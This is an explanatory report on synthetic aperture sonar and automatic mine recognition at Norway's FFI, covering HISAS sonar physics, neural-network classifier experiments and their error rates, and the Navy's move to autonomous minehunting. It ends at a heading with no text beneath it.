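# Synthetic aperture sonar and automatic mine recognition at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI)

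## Minehunting and how the HISAS sonar works

HISAS is a series of sonars that image the seabed in centimetre detail from an underwater robot. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) and the Norwegian technology company Kongsberg developed it, mainly to find sea mines. Kongsberg's marine business builds both the sonar and the robot, HUGIN, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) that carries out missions without a tether or anyone steering it. According to FFI's page *HUGIN*, the Armed Forces are the third partner in the work. *Advanced Processing for Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (Synnes, 2021), a doctoral thesis from FFI, credits the institute with the long-term research, Kongsberg Maritime with turning it into products, and the Royal Norwegian Navy with driving the development and being the first user.

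### The stages of minehunting

Mine countermeasures (MCM) covers all work to find, avoid or remove sea mines. Minesweeping sets mines off or cuts them loose without first locating each one. Minehunting uses sensors to find mines and deals with them one at a time, in four stages. Detection means noticing that something on the seabed might be a mine. Classification sorts these contacts into mine-like objects and everything else, mostly by size and shape. Identification determines what the object is, usually with a camera, and disposal destroys the mine or makes it harmless.

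Sonar does the first two jobs because cameras map the seabed too slowly. In *Search and monitoring of shipwreck and munitions dumpsites using HUGIN AUV*, Hansen, Lågstad and Sæbø (2019) put the mapping rate of HUGIN's sonar at about 400 square metres per second, if a second sonar fills the gap directly below the vehicle. The camera maps around 10 square metres per second from a height of 5 m, and only where the water is clear enough. Each object classified as a mine therefore needs a separate close visit, even if it is a rock, and any mine classified as a rock is left in place.

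Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor images and classifies them. Clutter means rocks, debris and spurious detections that are not the objects sought. Recall is the share of real objects of a class that the software labels correctly. A false alarm is clutter that the software labels as a target.

Bottom mines, which rest on the seabed, are hard to find partly because they are small, often about half a metre across, and partly because some return very little sound. Minehunting needs high-resolution sonar because of these "stealth" mines, according to a report from the Dutch applied research organisation (TNO, 2004). At coarse resolution, a mine, a boulder and a lobster pot may each appear as one bright pixel.

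Clutter remains a problem even at fine resolution. In April 2011 FFI and several foreign partners imaged a littered patch of seabed off Larvik, 50 by 80 m, at a theoretical resolution of 3 cm, then put four targets on it and imaged it again. Hansen and colleagues found it very difficult to pick out the new objects by eye, even with both images. The objects stood out only after the researchers aligned the images and subtracted one from the other, which a minehunter can't do in unfamiliar waters because there is no earlier image.

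### From sidescan to synthetic aperture

A sidescan sonar, the older standard tool, sends a pulse of sound (a ping) out to the side and records the echoes, which form one line of the image. The vehicle then moves forward and repeats the process. The delay of an echo gives the distance across the track to the object that reflected it. In that direction, the sonar can ideally separate objects as close together as c/2B, where c is the speed of sound and B is the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the pulse. With sound at 1,500 m/s and a bandwidth of 30 kHz, this limit is 2.5 cm at any distance.

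Resolution is worse along the track. Hansen, in *Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, derives the limit from two reflectors at slightly different angles from an array of receivers. Their echoes begin to cancel at the end of the array once their distances from that end differ by a quarter of a wavelength, and a longer array reaches that difference at a smaller angle. The smallest angle the array can separate is roughly λ/L, where λ is the wavelength and L is the array's length. The width this angle spans on the seabed grows with range, so the blur at range R is roughly λR/L.

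At 100 kHz the wavelength is 1.5 cm, so a 1 m array resolves about 1.5 m at a range of 100 m and 3 m at 200 m, which is too coarse to make out a half-metre mine. A longer array or a higher frequency would improve the resolution, but an array of more than a metre or two hardly fits on an AUV, and seawater absorbs high frequencies quickly. Hagen and Hansen (2008), in *Synthetic Aperture Sonar Challenges*, estimated that even a high-end sidescan sonar could hold 10 cm resolution only out to around 50 m.

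Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) gets its long array by moving a short one. As the vehicle travels, any given point on the seabed returns echoes to many successive positions, and the processing treats all those positions as parts of a single array. The most direct method is backprojection, which builds the image pixel by pixel:

- For each ping and each receiver element, the software computes the path from the transmitter to the pixel and back to the element, and divides it by the speed of sound.
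- It takes the value in the recording at exactly that delay.
- It adds up the values from all pings and elements.

The addition is coherent, which means it accounts for where each sound wave is in its cycle of crests and troughs. Echoes from a reflector at the pixel line up crest on crest and make the sum grow, while echoes from elsewhere arrive at mixed points in the cycle and largely cancel.

The resolution along the track is now λR/2L, where L is the length of the synthetic array. The extra factor of two appears because the transmitter moves along with the receivers. To resolve 3.5 cm at 100 m, the vehicle needs a synthetic aperture of about 21 m, which it covers in about ten seconds at 2 m/s. This improves the resolution from 1.5 m to a few centimetres at the same 1.5 cm wavelength.

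At 200 m the same resolution takes 43 m of travel. A single element of size d has a beam about λ/d wide, so a point at range R stays inside the beam while the vehicle travels λR/d. This distance grows in proportion to range, which provides the extra travel needed. Substituting it into the formula for resolution cancels both range and wavelength, leaving d/2, half the size of one element. A smaller element therefore gives a sharper image, the reverse of the rule for ordinary sonar, because its wider beam keeps each point in view for longer.

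Resolution is independent of range only in the ideal case, because echoes weaken with distance and a longer synthetic array is harder to keep accurate. *HISAS Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, a product page from the manufacturer, Kongsberg, gives a practical along-track resolution 1.5 to 2 times worse than half the element length.

### Knowing where the sonar was

All of this depends on the computed distances being right. If the sonar was 4 mm closer to the pixel than the software assumes, the calculated path out and back is 8 mm too long. That is about half a wavelength at 100 kHz, so a trough falls where the crest should be and the echo subtracts from the sum. The sonar's position must therefore usually be known to within a small fraction of a wavelength along the whole aperture. For SENSOTEK, the prototype that preceded HISAS, the University of Oslo lecture slides *SAR SAS* give the tolerance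 as 1 mm over 6.5 seconds.

Satellite positioning does not work underwater, so HUGIN carries an inertial navigation system, which adds up measured accelerations and rotations, and a Doppler log, which measures speed over the seabed. In *Robust synthetic aperture sonar for autonomous underwater vehicles*, Hansen judges that even advanced inertial navigation is generally not accurate enough for synthetic aperture sonar, except at very low frequencies. The sonar data must therefore be used to refine the estimate of the vehicle's motion, a technique called micronavigation or displaced phase centre processing.

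The software estimates how the vehicle moved between pings by comparing echoes at the phase centres, the midpoints between the transmitter and each receiver element. An echo that travels from transmitter to element is approximately the same as one that starts and ends at the midpoint between them. The row of midpoints is half as long as the receiver array, so the vehicle can advance at most half the array's length between pings without leaving holes in the synthetic array. For a 1.2 m array the limit is 60 cm. If the vehicle advances a little less, the last few midpoints of one ping fall on the same spots as the first few of the next, and those pairs should record nearly identical echoes from the seabed. The software finds which midpoints match and how far their echoes have shifted in time, then uses this to calculate the vehicle's forward and sideways movement.

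Overlap reduces coverage. The vehicle must also wait for the farthest echo before it pings again, so the maximum range is cL/4v, where L is now the length of the physical receiver array and v is the vehicle's speed. A 1.2 m array at 2 m/s could reach 225 m with no overlap. The published range for HISAS at that speed is 200 m to each side, which leaves a small margin for micronavigation.

HISAS has two receiver arrays on each side of the vehicle, one about 30 cm above the other. The delay between the two arrays is slightly different for an echo from a raised point than for an echo from flat seabed at the same range. This delay gives the angle of arrival, and the angle and range together give the height. Because wave crests look alike, the measured shift could be off by a whole number of wavelengths. Software resolves this ambiguity by assuming a continuous surface or by comparing several frequencies.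 The height map helps in judging the shape of an object. It also helps in forming the image, because backprojection needs the depth of the seabed to get the distances right whenever the vehicle has not run perfectly straight. FFI's processing can therefore make a coarse height map first, then the image, then a finer height map.

### From SENSOTEK to HISAS 1032

FFI and Kongsberg Maritime began their joint synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) project in 2000. Without waiting for that project, the Navy took delivery of a HUGIN with a SAS from another maker, EdgeTech, in January 2004. The EdgeTech sonar eventually worked well in benign conditions, but according to Hagen and Hansen, it also showed how much development was still needed for harder conditions.

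The partners' own prototype, SENSOTEK, was installed on FFI's research vehicle HUGIN I in 2005 according to Hansen, Sæbø and colleagues (2007), or in 2004 according to Hagen and Hansen. The 2007 paper, *The SENSOTEK Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, reports trials in water 10 to 200 m deep. An early Kongsberg Maritime announcement, *First field results for the HISAS Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, includes an image of a wreck off Horten, for which FFI did the signal processing. Each beam in the image combined 40 consecutive pings, and the wire from the bow to the top of the mast is visible.

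Kongsberg sold the first product, HISAS 1030, with FOCUS, the processing software that FFI wrote. The sonar's receiver arrays have 32 elements each, and it normally works in a 30 kHz band around 100 kHz. Sea trials began in 2007, and the Navy's first vehicle with the sonar passed its factory acceptance test in March 2008. FFI acquired a HUGIN the same year, added an experimental low-frequency transmitter in 2012 and upgraded the sonar to HISAS 1032 in 2014. A later variant with dual receivers covers a strip about 1,000 m wide, according to OE Digital's *Kongsberg Unveils HUGIN SUPERIOR AUV* (2018). In 2026 Kongsberg launched HISAS2020, which works at 120 to 210 kHz and fits vehicles other than HUGIN. Kongsberg's *Validated at sea* reports its first trials.

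The published resolutions mix theory, specification and measurement. The table keeps them apart; Kongsberg's *HISAS 1030* is the sales brochure for that model.

| Sonar | Resolution | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENSOTEK | approaching 1 cm | theoretical | Hansen and colleagues |
| HISAS prototype | about 4 × 4 cm | manufacturer's figure for a trial image | Kongsberg Maritime |
| HISAS 1030 | 2 × 2 cm | theoretical, manufacturer | Kongsberg |
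| HISAS 1030 | 3 × 3 cm | typical specification, FFI | Hansen |
| HISAS 1030 | better than 5 × 5 cm | practical, manufacturer | Kongsberg |
| HISAS 1032 | about 3 × 3 cm | theoretical, FFI | Hansen and colleagues |
| HISAS 1032 Dual Receiver | 5 × 5 cm | typical in mission imagery, trade press | OE Digital |
| HISAS2020 | about 1.3 × 1.3 cm | manufacturer's estimate from sea trials | Kongsberg |

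The difference between the 2 cm and 3 cm along-track resolutions given for HISAS 1030 probably comes from the processing. A 1.2 m array with 32 elements has elements 3.75 cm long, and the resolution is half that length, just under 2 cm. In one published example, Hansen used only two-thirds of each element's beam, which gives 2.8 cm.

### A mine in the image

In a sonar image, a mine appears as a bright patch with a dark patch behind it. The bright patch is the echo from the side facing the sonar. The dark patch is the shadow, where the mine blocks the sound from reaching the seabed. The shadow's outline is the mine's silhouette, stretched along the seabed.

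In an example from Kongsberg, a cylindrical exercise mine 2 m long and 53 cm in diameter lay on cluttered seabed at a range of 45 m. The vehicle ran 3 m below the surface in 10 to 13 m of water. From that height, a half-metre object casts a shadow roughly 3 m long, so the shadow can show more of the object's shape than the echo does. The sonar's resolution determines how much of that shape is visible. *Image Enhancement in Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, by Hansen, Groen and Callow, compares sidescan sonar with SAS at a range of 100 m. At that range, a typical modern mine covers 2 independent pixels along the track with a sidescan and more than 15 with a good SAS.

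SAS blurs the edges of an object's shadow. The vehicle moves while it collects the aperture, so the shadow shifts across the seabed, and echoes from ground that was hidden only part of the time leak into it. Hansen and his co-authors refocused the processing on the shadow and tested this on 100 simulated images of a one-metre plate on rippled sand. Their estimate of the outline became 2.5 times as accurate at the far end of the shadow. Refocusing blurs surrounding objects, so it suits a small area around an already detected contact. They proposed feeding the reprocessed images of such areas to recognition software.

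An object's echo and shadow also vary with its condition. Off Horten, HUGIN imaged two steel drums with sonar, each about 0.9 m long and 0.6 m across, and later photographed them. One drum had a deep, fairly clean shadow. In the sonar image of the other, the back wall was visible and the shadow contained stray echoes. The photographs showed that this drum had holes and severe damage, so sound had passed through it. Drums of this size are similar in size to mines, which is one reason identification still requires a camera.

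### What spoils an image

Navigation errors degrade the image most. Any error left after micronavigation blurs the image, and an unsteady vehicle can also produce grating lobes, which are false copies of strong reflectors some distance from the real ones. Hansen, Callow and colleagues (2011) showed images of severe cases in *Challenges in Seafloor Imaging and Mapping With Synthetic Aperture Sonar* and concluded that navigation was "still the most important challenge to overcome". Currents make navigation harder because a vehicle that has to point partly into the current to hold its course moves slightly sideways, so its midpoints no longer fall exactly on top of one another.

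A wrong sound speed has a similar effect, since it turns correct distances into wrong delays. In Horten's inner harbour, in 13 m of water, the speed fell from 1,507 m/s at the vehicle to 1,483 m/s at the seabed. Processing with the speed at the vehicle blurred the image slightly, and Hagen and Hansen removed the blur with a correction that estimates the error from the image itself. Such corrections work locally but do less well on a large image where the error varies.

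Noise matters most at the far edge of the image, where the echoes are weakest. Some graininess, called speckle, remains even in a perfect recording, because each pixel contains many small scatterers whose echoes interfere at random.

Shallow water also causes multipath, in which sound reaches the sonar by way of the sea surface. Multipath fills in shadows and disturbs micronavigation, and it can be hard to spot because the false echoes may look like ordinary bright seabed. Hansen found them by measuring coherence, the degree to which two receivers record the same signal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under certain assumptions, a coherence γ converts to a signal-to-noise ratio of γ/(1 − γ), so 0.9 means nine parts signal to one part noise and 0.5 means equal parts. On a run with the vehicle at 5 m depth and the seabed at about 18 m, some areas had strong echoes but low coherence, and the usable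 range varied considerably along the track. Software can use such measures to flag bad images automatically. To counter multipath during a mission, Hansen recommends more overlap between pings, although this reduces the area of seabed covered per hour.

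## FFI's experiments in automatic mine recognition

FFI's published recognition software processes a finished SAS image in two steps. First, a blob detector marks places that might contain an object. The software then cuts out a 299 by 299 pixel snippet around each place, and a classifier labels it as a cylinder, a truncated cone, a wedge or clutter. Many bottom mines have roughly one of the first three shapes.

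FFI researchers Narada Warakagoda and Øivind Midtgaard have published a series of experiments on the classifier. In *Utilizing imaging geometry meta-data in classification of synthetic aperture sonar images* (2022), they used HISAS 1030 images of areas where they knew the positions of the cylinders, cones and wedges. Software could therefore label the snippets automatically, so the labels don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the images. The known positions also suggest that these objects were laid for exercises.

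An object that the blob detector misses never reaches the classifier. If the detector finds 90% of the mines and the classifier recognises 60% of those, together they find 54%. The FFI papers report recall for the classifier alone, so their figures are upper limits for the combined system.

### Adaptive template matching

Template matching compares the image of an unknown object with the expected image of a known object. In sonar, each known object needs more than one template, because its shadow depends on where the sonar was. On flat seabed, an object of height h at a horizontal distance R from a sonar at altitude H casts a shadow of length hR/(H − h). With the sonar 20 m above the seabed, a half-metre object casts a shadow of about 1.3 m at a distance of 50 m and 3.8 m at 150 m. A cylinder also looks different from the side and from the end, and a sloping seabed stretches or shortens the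 shadow.

FFI's older method, adaptive template matching, simulates a new sonar image, or template, of a shape for each contact and compares it with the real image. A good fit is evidence that the object has that shape. The software takes range and altitude from the sonar's records and estimates the object's orientation and the slope of the seabed from the image. Midelfart and Midtgaard presented the method at a European underwater acoustics conference in 2010. *A template matching procedure for automatic target recognition* (Myers and Fawcett, 2010) describes a similar method from outside FFI, which compares both the simulated echo and the simulated shadow with the real image.

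The method needs a model of the mine's shape but no sonar images of the mine, so it is useful for mine types that nobody has imaged. It depends on the real object resembling the model. For example, a template of an intact drum would probably fit the damaged drum off Horten poorly.

### Networks that start from photographs

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns the differences between classes from labelled examples. FFI had few examples of the objects it wanted to recognise. Of the about 72,000 snippets in the 2022 data, only 1,000 showed cylinders, 1,200 cones and 200 wedges.

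Warakagoda and Midtgaard therefore started from Inception-ResNet-v2, a network that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and combines their responses, layer by layer, into larger patterns. The FFI researchers gave it a new final layer with one output for each of their four classes, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training with sonar snippets. Some of what the network has learned from photographs, such as how to pick out edges and corners, is also useful in sonar images.

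In *Vision transformers for sonar image classification*, Warakagoda and Midtgaard (2024) tried retraining only the new final layer, which is quicker, and retraining the whole network. Recall was poor when they retrained only the final layer. Retraining the whole network gave better results, and they suggest this may be because sonar images differ so much from photographs.

Clutter outnumbered objects by almost 30 to 1 in the 2022 data, so a network could do well in training by classifying everything as clutter. To counter this, the researchers gave errors on the rare classes more weight. They also enlarged the training set with flipped and shifted copies of the snippets, flipping only along the across-track direction.

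### Using range and altitude

Sonar images, unlike most photographs, come with a record of the distance to the object. In 2022 Warakagoda and Midtgaard tried two ways of using range and altitude. The simpler one fed both numbers into the network along with the image. The other used them to simulate a sonar image of the object, and trained the network to represent the real and simulated images similarly. This is a form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training data.

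Both improved on the plain network by most measures, and the simulated images helped more. However, the paper reports the best test-set value of each measure from any point in training, which makes every version look somewhat better than it would in use.

Warakagoda and Midtgaard (2023) developed the second approach further in *Deep Learning Based SAS Image Classification with Supplementary Information of Imaging Geometry*. They again had about 72,000 HISAS 1030 snippets, now with around 1,400 cylinders, 1,200 cones and 200 wedges. They put about 90% in the training set and the rest in the test set, then added flipped and shifted copies to both, giving about 140,000 training images and 20,000 test images.

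For each training image, the simulator needs the object's orientation and the slope of the seabed, as well as the range and altitude. An algorithm from the 2010 template-matching work estimates them. The network turns the real image and the simulated image each into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Training adds a penalty of (l − e^(−d))², averaged over the training set, where d is the distance between the two vectors and l is 1 if the images belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. The penalty is zero when the vectors of two same-class images coincide, and for images of different classes it shrinks as the vectors move apart. The network is also trained to classify both images correctly.

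In 2023, FFI began simulating images during testing too. For each unknown snippet, the software simulates a cylinder, a cone and a wedge under the same conditions and measures the distance between each simulated image's feature vector and the real image's. It converts these distances to scores, with 0.9 for the nearest shape and 0.1 for the farthest. The software then gives each shape the higher of this score and the classifier's probability, and leaves the classifier's probability for clutter unchanged.

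The nearest shape gets a value of 0.9 even when the object is a rock and none fits well. The combined system can therefore label an object as clutter only if the classifier gives clutter a probability of at least 0.9. This makes the system slightly more likely to classify an object as a mine.

### The errors behind 96% accuracy

The 2023 paper includes a confusion matrix, a table that compares each snippet's true class with the label it received. These results are for the regularised network with the classifier working alone. The last column is calculated from the counts.

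| True class | Labelled cylinder | Labelled cone | Labelled wedge | Labelled clutter | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 444 | 0 | 0 | 438 | 50.3% |
| Truncated cone | 0 | 540 | 0 | 112 | 82.8% |
| Wedge | 0 | 0 | 17 | 139 | 10.9% |
| Clutter | 24 | 48 | 36 | 19,325 | 99.4% |

The network labelled 20,326 of the 21,123 snippets correctly, an accuracy of 96.2% (the paper gives 95.9%). But it missed 689 of the 1,690 real objects, labelling half the cylinders and almost nine in ten wedges as clutter. These misses hardly affect the accuracy because 92% of the snippets are clutter, so a program that labelled everything as clutter would be 92% accurate without finding any mines.

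The network raised only 108 false alarms, labelling about 0.6% of the clutter as objects. Nine in ten of the snippets it labelled as objects were labelled correctly. It never labelled one shape as another, so all its errors were either clutter labelled as objects or objects labelled as clutter. The latter are more serious for a minehunter.

Using simulated images at test time changed the results little. The combined system recognised 16 more cylinders and 7 more cones, but it also produced 17 more false alarms and did no better on wedges. Warakagoda and Midtgaard write that the improvements do not seem significant.

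The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The four recalls in the matrix average 60.9%, but the results table gives 50.9% for the same network. The gap is wider when the software uses only the distances to the simulated images, where the matrix implies 61.5% and the table gives 41.2%. The distances alone therefore do clearly worse than the classifier according to the table, but about as well according to the matrix. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the counts in the matrix are easier to check.

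It is also unclear how much the simulated images helped in training. Accuracy rose from 67.7% for the plain network to 95.9% for the regularised one, but mean recall in the paper's table rose only from 49.3% to 50.9%. If both networks were tested on the same images, the plain one must have raised false alarms on at least a quarter of the clutter, because there were too few real objects to account for all its errors. The regularised network would then have raised far fewer false alarms.

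The plain network did much better on another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), scoring 90.2% against 76.4%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen non-member. It doesn't depend on the threshold the software uses to separate mines from clutter, which is why Warakagoda and Midtgaard call it highly suitable for this problem. The plain network therefore ranked snippets better, even though its threshold was poorly placed. A stricter threshold might have removed many of its false alarms, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

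The test also contains fewer separate images than the total in the matrix. A tenth of 1,400 cylinders is 140, so the 882 cylinders in the matrix are probably about 140 snippets, each with several flipped or shifted copies. The 156 wedges would come from about 20 snippets. The result for wedges is bad, but it could have been quite different with another 20 snippets.

### Transformers and larger networks

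By 2024, vision transformers, a newer kind of network, had outperformed convolutional networks on photographs. A vision transformer divides an image into patches (196 in the models FFI used) and calculates for each patch how much weight to give every other patch. It can therefore directly relate distant parts of an image, such as an object's echo and the far end of its shadow. However, it has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it may need more training data.

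Warakagoda and Midtgaard compared four transformers with the convolutional network Inception-ResNet-v2 on a larger set of about 90,000 HISAS snippets, of which around 5,000 showed objects. All five had almost the same accuracy. Inception-ResNet-v2 had the best recall. DeiT-Small, a transformer with 22 million parameters, had the best AUC and the best precision, which is the share of snippets assigned to a class that belong to it.

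The larger ViT-Base did better than Inception-ResNet-v2 on photographs but not on sonar images. Its accuracy on the test set peaked and then fell during training, while that of the convolutional network kept rising. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting, in which a network learns its training images too closely and gets worse on new ones. They recommended smaller transformers for small sonar datasets.

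Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, judged large networks more favourably. Their work has no connection with the FFI experiments and used different data. They started with 500,000 image patches from three locations, then removed or duplicated patches to get about 18,500 per location. Their networks only had to tell targets from non-targets. They trained each network on two locations and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each location was used once for testing.

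Their main measure was average precision, which summarises how precise a network remains as the threshold is lowered to find more targets. The table compares the smallest and largest versions of each of their six designs at three stages: trained on sonar data alone, pretrained on ImageNet, and pretrained on ImageNet with further regularisation. ViT, Swin and HiViT are transformers, and the others are convolutional.

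| Design | Parameters (millions) | Sonar only | ImageNet start | ImageNet start and regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24 → 58 | 57.4 → 54.4 | 67.8 → 74.4 | 79.5 → 82.5 |
| ResNeXt | 23 → 58 | 57.6 → 53.2 | 74.8 → 71.4 | 79.9 → 89.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 28 → 88 | 19.4 → 19.7 | 49.7 → 78.6 | 57.2 → 84.4 |
| ViT | 22 → 303 | 50.7 → 54.0 | 52.0 → 63.0 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Swin | 28 → 87 | 57.1 → 52.2 | 57.6 → 75.9 | 73.3 → 84.7 |
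| HiViT | 37 → 78 | 53.6 → 54.7 | 53.7 → 57.5 | 67.9 → 69.8 |

With the full training scheme, larger versions of ConvNeXt, Swin and ResNeXt gained between 10 and 27 points. Two small networks from earlier sonar research scored only 55 and 57 under the same scheme. The largest ViT scored slightly below the smallest, and moving up one size in ResNet lowered the score by 0.2 points, so the abstract's description of extra size as "never harmful" is nearly, but not strictly, right.

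Network size alone had much less effect. Among networks trained only on sonar images, the larger version was worse in three of the six designs and barely better in ConvNeXt. Pretraining on ImageNet raised average precision for every network. In the four networks where the researchers compared pretraining data, ImageNet's photographs worked better than radar or ultrasound images. Moore and colleagues think ImageNet's size and variety outweigh the closer resemblance of radar and ultrasound images to sonar.

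This conflicts less with FFI's results than it appears to. The large transformer that disappointed FFI was a ViT, and in the later study ViTs also gained nothing from size with regularisation. FFI did not try Swin or ConvNeXt. For its 2024 work, it describes only flips and shifts as measures against overfitting, whereas Moore and colleagues tuned several. FFI's advice to prefer small transformers looks sound for ViT-type networks with light regularisation, but it is not a reason to avoid trying larger networks of other designs.

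### Testing on a new seabed

A navy needs to know how a classifier will perform in places where it has no training images. FFI's papers describe setting aside about a tenth of the snippets for testing and mention no split by location. Without one, snippets of the same object from different passes, or of the same stretch of seabed, could end up in both the training and test sets. Such a test can show whether a network can tell the four classes apart under familiar conditions, and which of two networks does it better. It gives little evidence of how a network would perform on a seabed with different rocks, ripples or mud.

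The 2024 experiment also had no separate validation set, so the researchers tracked training progress on the test set itself. The error measure that training is meant to reduce varied erratically on that set. Warakagoda and Midtgaard say this may mean that the training and test sets differed in character, which would be a warning sign in a test on familiar ground.

Leaving a whole location out of training is a much better test of how a network will do on a new seabed, but it has limits. Three locations give only three trials, and the results are averages over them, so good results at two locations could hide a failure at the third. Moore and colleagues also chose their regularisation settings by how well the networks did on the left-out locations, so the scores are probably a little optimistic, even though the networks weren't trained on those images. A new location also doesn't necessarily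 contain a new type of mine.

The proportion of mines also affects precision, so average precision from a balanced test can't be carried over to a seabed where mines are rare. Moore and colleagues tested with about 30 non-targets for every 7 targets. At that ratio, a classifier that finds 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 2% of the non-targets would be right in 91% of its alarms. In their validation set, which had 159 non-targets for each target, the same classifier would be right in only 22% of its alarms.

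### SITAR

Kongsberg sells an ATR product, SITAR, which it developed with FFI. Kongsberg's *Safer, faster, and more effective mine countermeasures operations* traces the software's origins to the mid-1990s. SITAR can run on Kongsberg's vehicles during a mission and produce a list of targets on board, or process the data afterwards. Kongsberg does not specify whether it uses template matching, the kinds of networks in FFI's papers, or a combination. Hydro International's *Kongsberg Discovery launches SAS Target Assistant with Cathx Ocean’s Clarity software* describes a separate tool for seabed surveys, SAS Target Assistant, which Kongsberg Discovery made with the imaging company Cathx Ocean.

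Kongsberg says SITAR has been trained to recognise specific mine types, and that new types are added through "controlled retraining processes". Kongsberg doesn't say how many images a new type requires, whether simulated images are enough, or who does the retraining. If SITAR is a neural network, retraining can change how well it recognises the old types, so each new version would need testing on them as well as on the new one.

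The company describes SITAR's recognition as highly accurate but doesn't give a recall or false alarm rate, or say which seabeds it tested the software on. FFI's published results don't show how accurate SITAR is, because they come from experimental classifiers that used four broad classes, while SITAR is meant to recognise specific mine types.

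## The Norwegian Navy's move to autonomous minehunting

The Royal Norwegian Navy has used HUGIN from crewed minehunters since the early 2000s. It now plans to replace those ships with unmanned vehicles that people will control from outside the minefield. The Navy had once planned to have the whole system working in 2028, but in March 2026 the new equipment was still out to tender, and the government expected deliveries to begin in 2028.

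### Reasons for the change

A traditional minehunter takes its crew into waters that may hold mines. If unmanned vehicles do the search, the crewed ship can stay outside those waters. The Navy also needs new equipment because its ships are old. According to *Autonomi innen fremtidig MCM* (Hauge and Fardal, 2019), a joint presentation by the Navy and FFI, Norwegian mine countermeasures (MCM) vessels date from 1990 to 1995 and had an expected life of 25 years. Of the original nine, two Oksøy-class minehunters and two Alta-class minesweepers remained in 2019.

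The Navy clears old minefields even in peacetime. British aircraft mined the inlets to Oslo during the Second World War, first in the inner fjord in 1940 and 1941, then in the outer fjord from September 1944 to April 1945. The Oksøy ships cleared these fields in the mid-1990s, but more than 30 new objects were found some years later and several more in 2018, according to *Exploiting performance measures from advanced SAS systems for autonomous MCM operations*, a set of slides by FFI's research manager for underwater robotics (Sæbø, 2019).

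Sæbø doesn't specify how many of the new objects were mines, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate for the 1990s clearance. They show that a cleared area can still hold objects worth investigating, which is a reason to search again with better sonar even where no crew is at risk. An AUV helps with both detection and crew safety, because it carries the sonar close to the seabed while the crew stays at a distance.

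In wartime the Navy would have to keep ports open for allied reinforcements. *Forsvarsløftet*, the Norwegian government's March 2026 proposal to Parliament on the long-term defence plan, gives this and the need to keep coastal sea lanes open as reasons for prioritising the new mine countermeasures.

### From a demonstration to four vehicles

The Armed Forces were slow to back Hugin, the vehicle the Navy now relies on. Military intelligence funded FFI's first test vehicle, AUV Demo, which covered 109 nautical miles in the Skagerrak in May 1993, but that funding then ended. The oil company Statoil paid for the next stage because it needed maps of the deep seabed. According to FFI's *The story of Hugin*, FFI's part of that work was the vehicle itself, the launch and recovery system, and the navigation and control software, while Kongsberg Simrad, now Kongsberg Maritime, provided the electronics,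 power systems, acoustic positioning, communications and sensors.

On 6 December 2001 FFI demonstrated HUGIN to the Navy's leaders from the minehunter KNM Karmøy. The team had borrowed a launch system and fitted temporary equipment for acoustic communication and positioning shortly beforehand. HUGIN sent live data to the ship, then continued alone. After recovering the vehicle and downloading its data, the team saw that it had automatically found all four dummy mines. FFI's account omits the number of false alarms, and four dummies are too few to establish a detection rate. The demonstration still persuaded the Navy, which decided a few months later to refit KNM Karmøy for HUGIN, and a project began to adapt the vehicle to minehunting. The Navy's first synthetic aperture sonar followed in 2004 and its first HISAS in 2008.

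In 2017 the Norwegian Defence Materiel Agency, which buys equipment for the Armed Forces, ordered four more HUGINs from Kongsberg Maritime for NOK 155 million. Naval Today's *Royal Norwegian Navy to get Hugin AUVs for mine countermeasure tasks* reports that the order also covered mission planning and analysis systems, training, maintenance, and launch and recovery equipment. Some of the launch and recovery equipment was for the Navy's minehunters, but two sets came in mobile containers that fit several types of vessel, so the Navy could start using HUGIN without depending entirely on its old ships.

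Each vehicle can dive to 3,000 m. Besides the sonar, it carries a multibeam echo sounder for mapping, a laser camera and a black-and-white still camera. It can process SAS images and run ATR during a mission. FFI supplied MCM Insite, software that estimates how well a search has gone.

### One sortie off Elba

A minehunting AUV normally follows a fixed plan, in which an operator sets the direction and spacing of its tracks. The vehicle collects data along these tracks, and people then analyse the data and plan a second mission to photograph the contacts. The first mission leaves gaps if the sonar's range is shorter than expected, and wastes time on tracks that are too close together if the range is longer.

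FFI tested an alternative in the Multi-national AutoNomous EXperiment (MANEX'13), held off the Italian island of Elba from 30 September to 25 October 2013 with NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation. In a single sortie, HUGIN did the following without an operator stepping in:

1. It surveyed the area and turned the sonar recordings into SAS images on board.
2. It adjusted the spacing of its tracks to the quality of the images.
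3. It ran ATR on the images to find mine-like objects.
4. It planned a route back to those contacts.
5. It followed the route and photographed them.

The vehicle returned with a sonar snippet and photographs of the mine-like objects it had detected. Analysts could start with a short list of contacts instead of raw survey data, and the vehicle did not need a second launch.

The adaptive spacing relied on coherence, which drops where echoes are weak or multipath disturbs them. If the images were good out to 200 m on one track but only 120 m on the next, the vehicle would have to place the following track closer to avoid leaving a strip of poor data in between.

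Sæbø's slides show four contacts from the trial that the software classified. It labelled one as a Rockan, a Swedish bottom mine, with a score of 81%, one as a cylinder with 99%, and two as Mantas, Italian bottom mines shaped like a truncated cone, with 99% and 63%. These scores appear to be the software's confidence in each label. The trial is good evidence that the whole chain could run on board in 2013. However, Sæbø gives no count of missed objects or false alarms, so the trial provides little evidence of how many mines the chain would find.

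Ten years later FFI was still working on most of the individual links. *R&D support to Royal Norwegian Navy programs* (Andersen, 2023) listed adaptive track planning, ATR based on deep learning, identification and quality control of camera images among FFI's research areas for AUVs. FFI also held three-week MCM trials every year, with the Navy taking part.

### How MCM Insite judges a search

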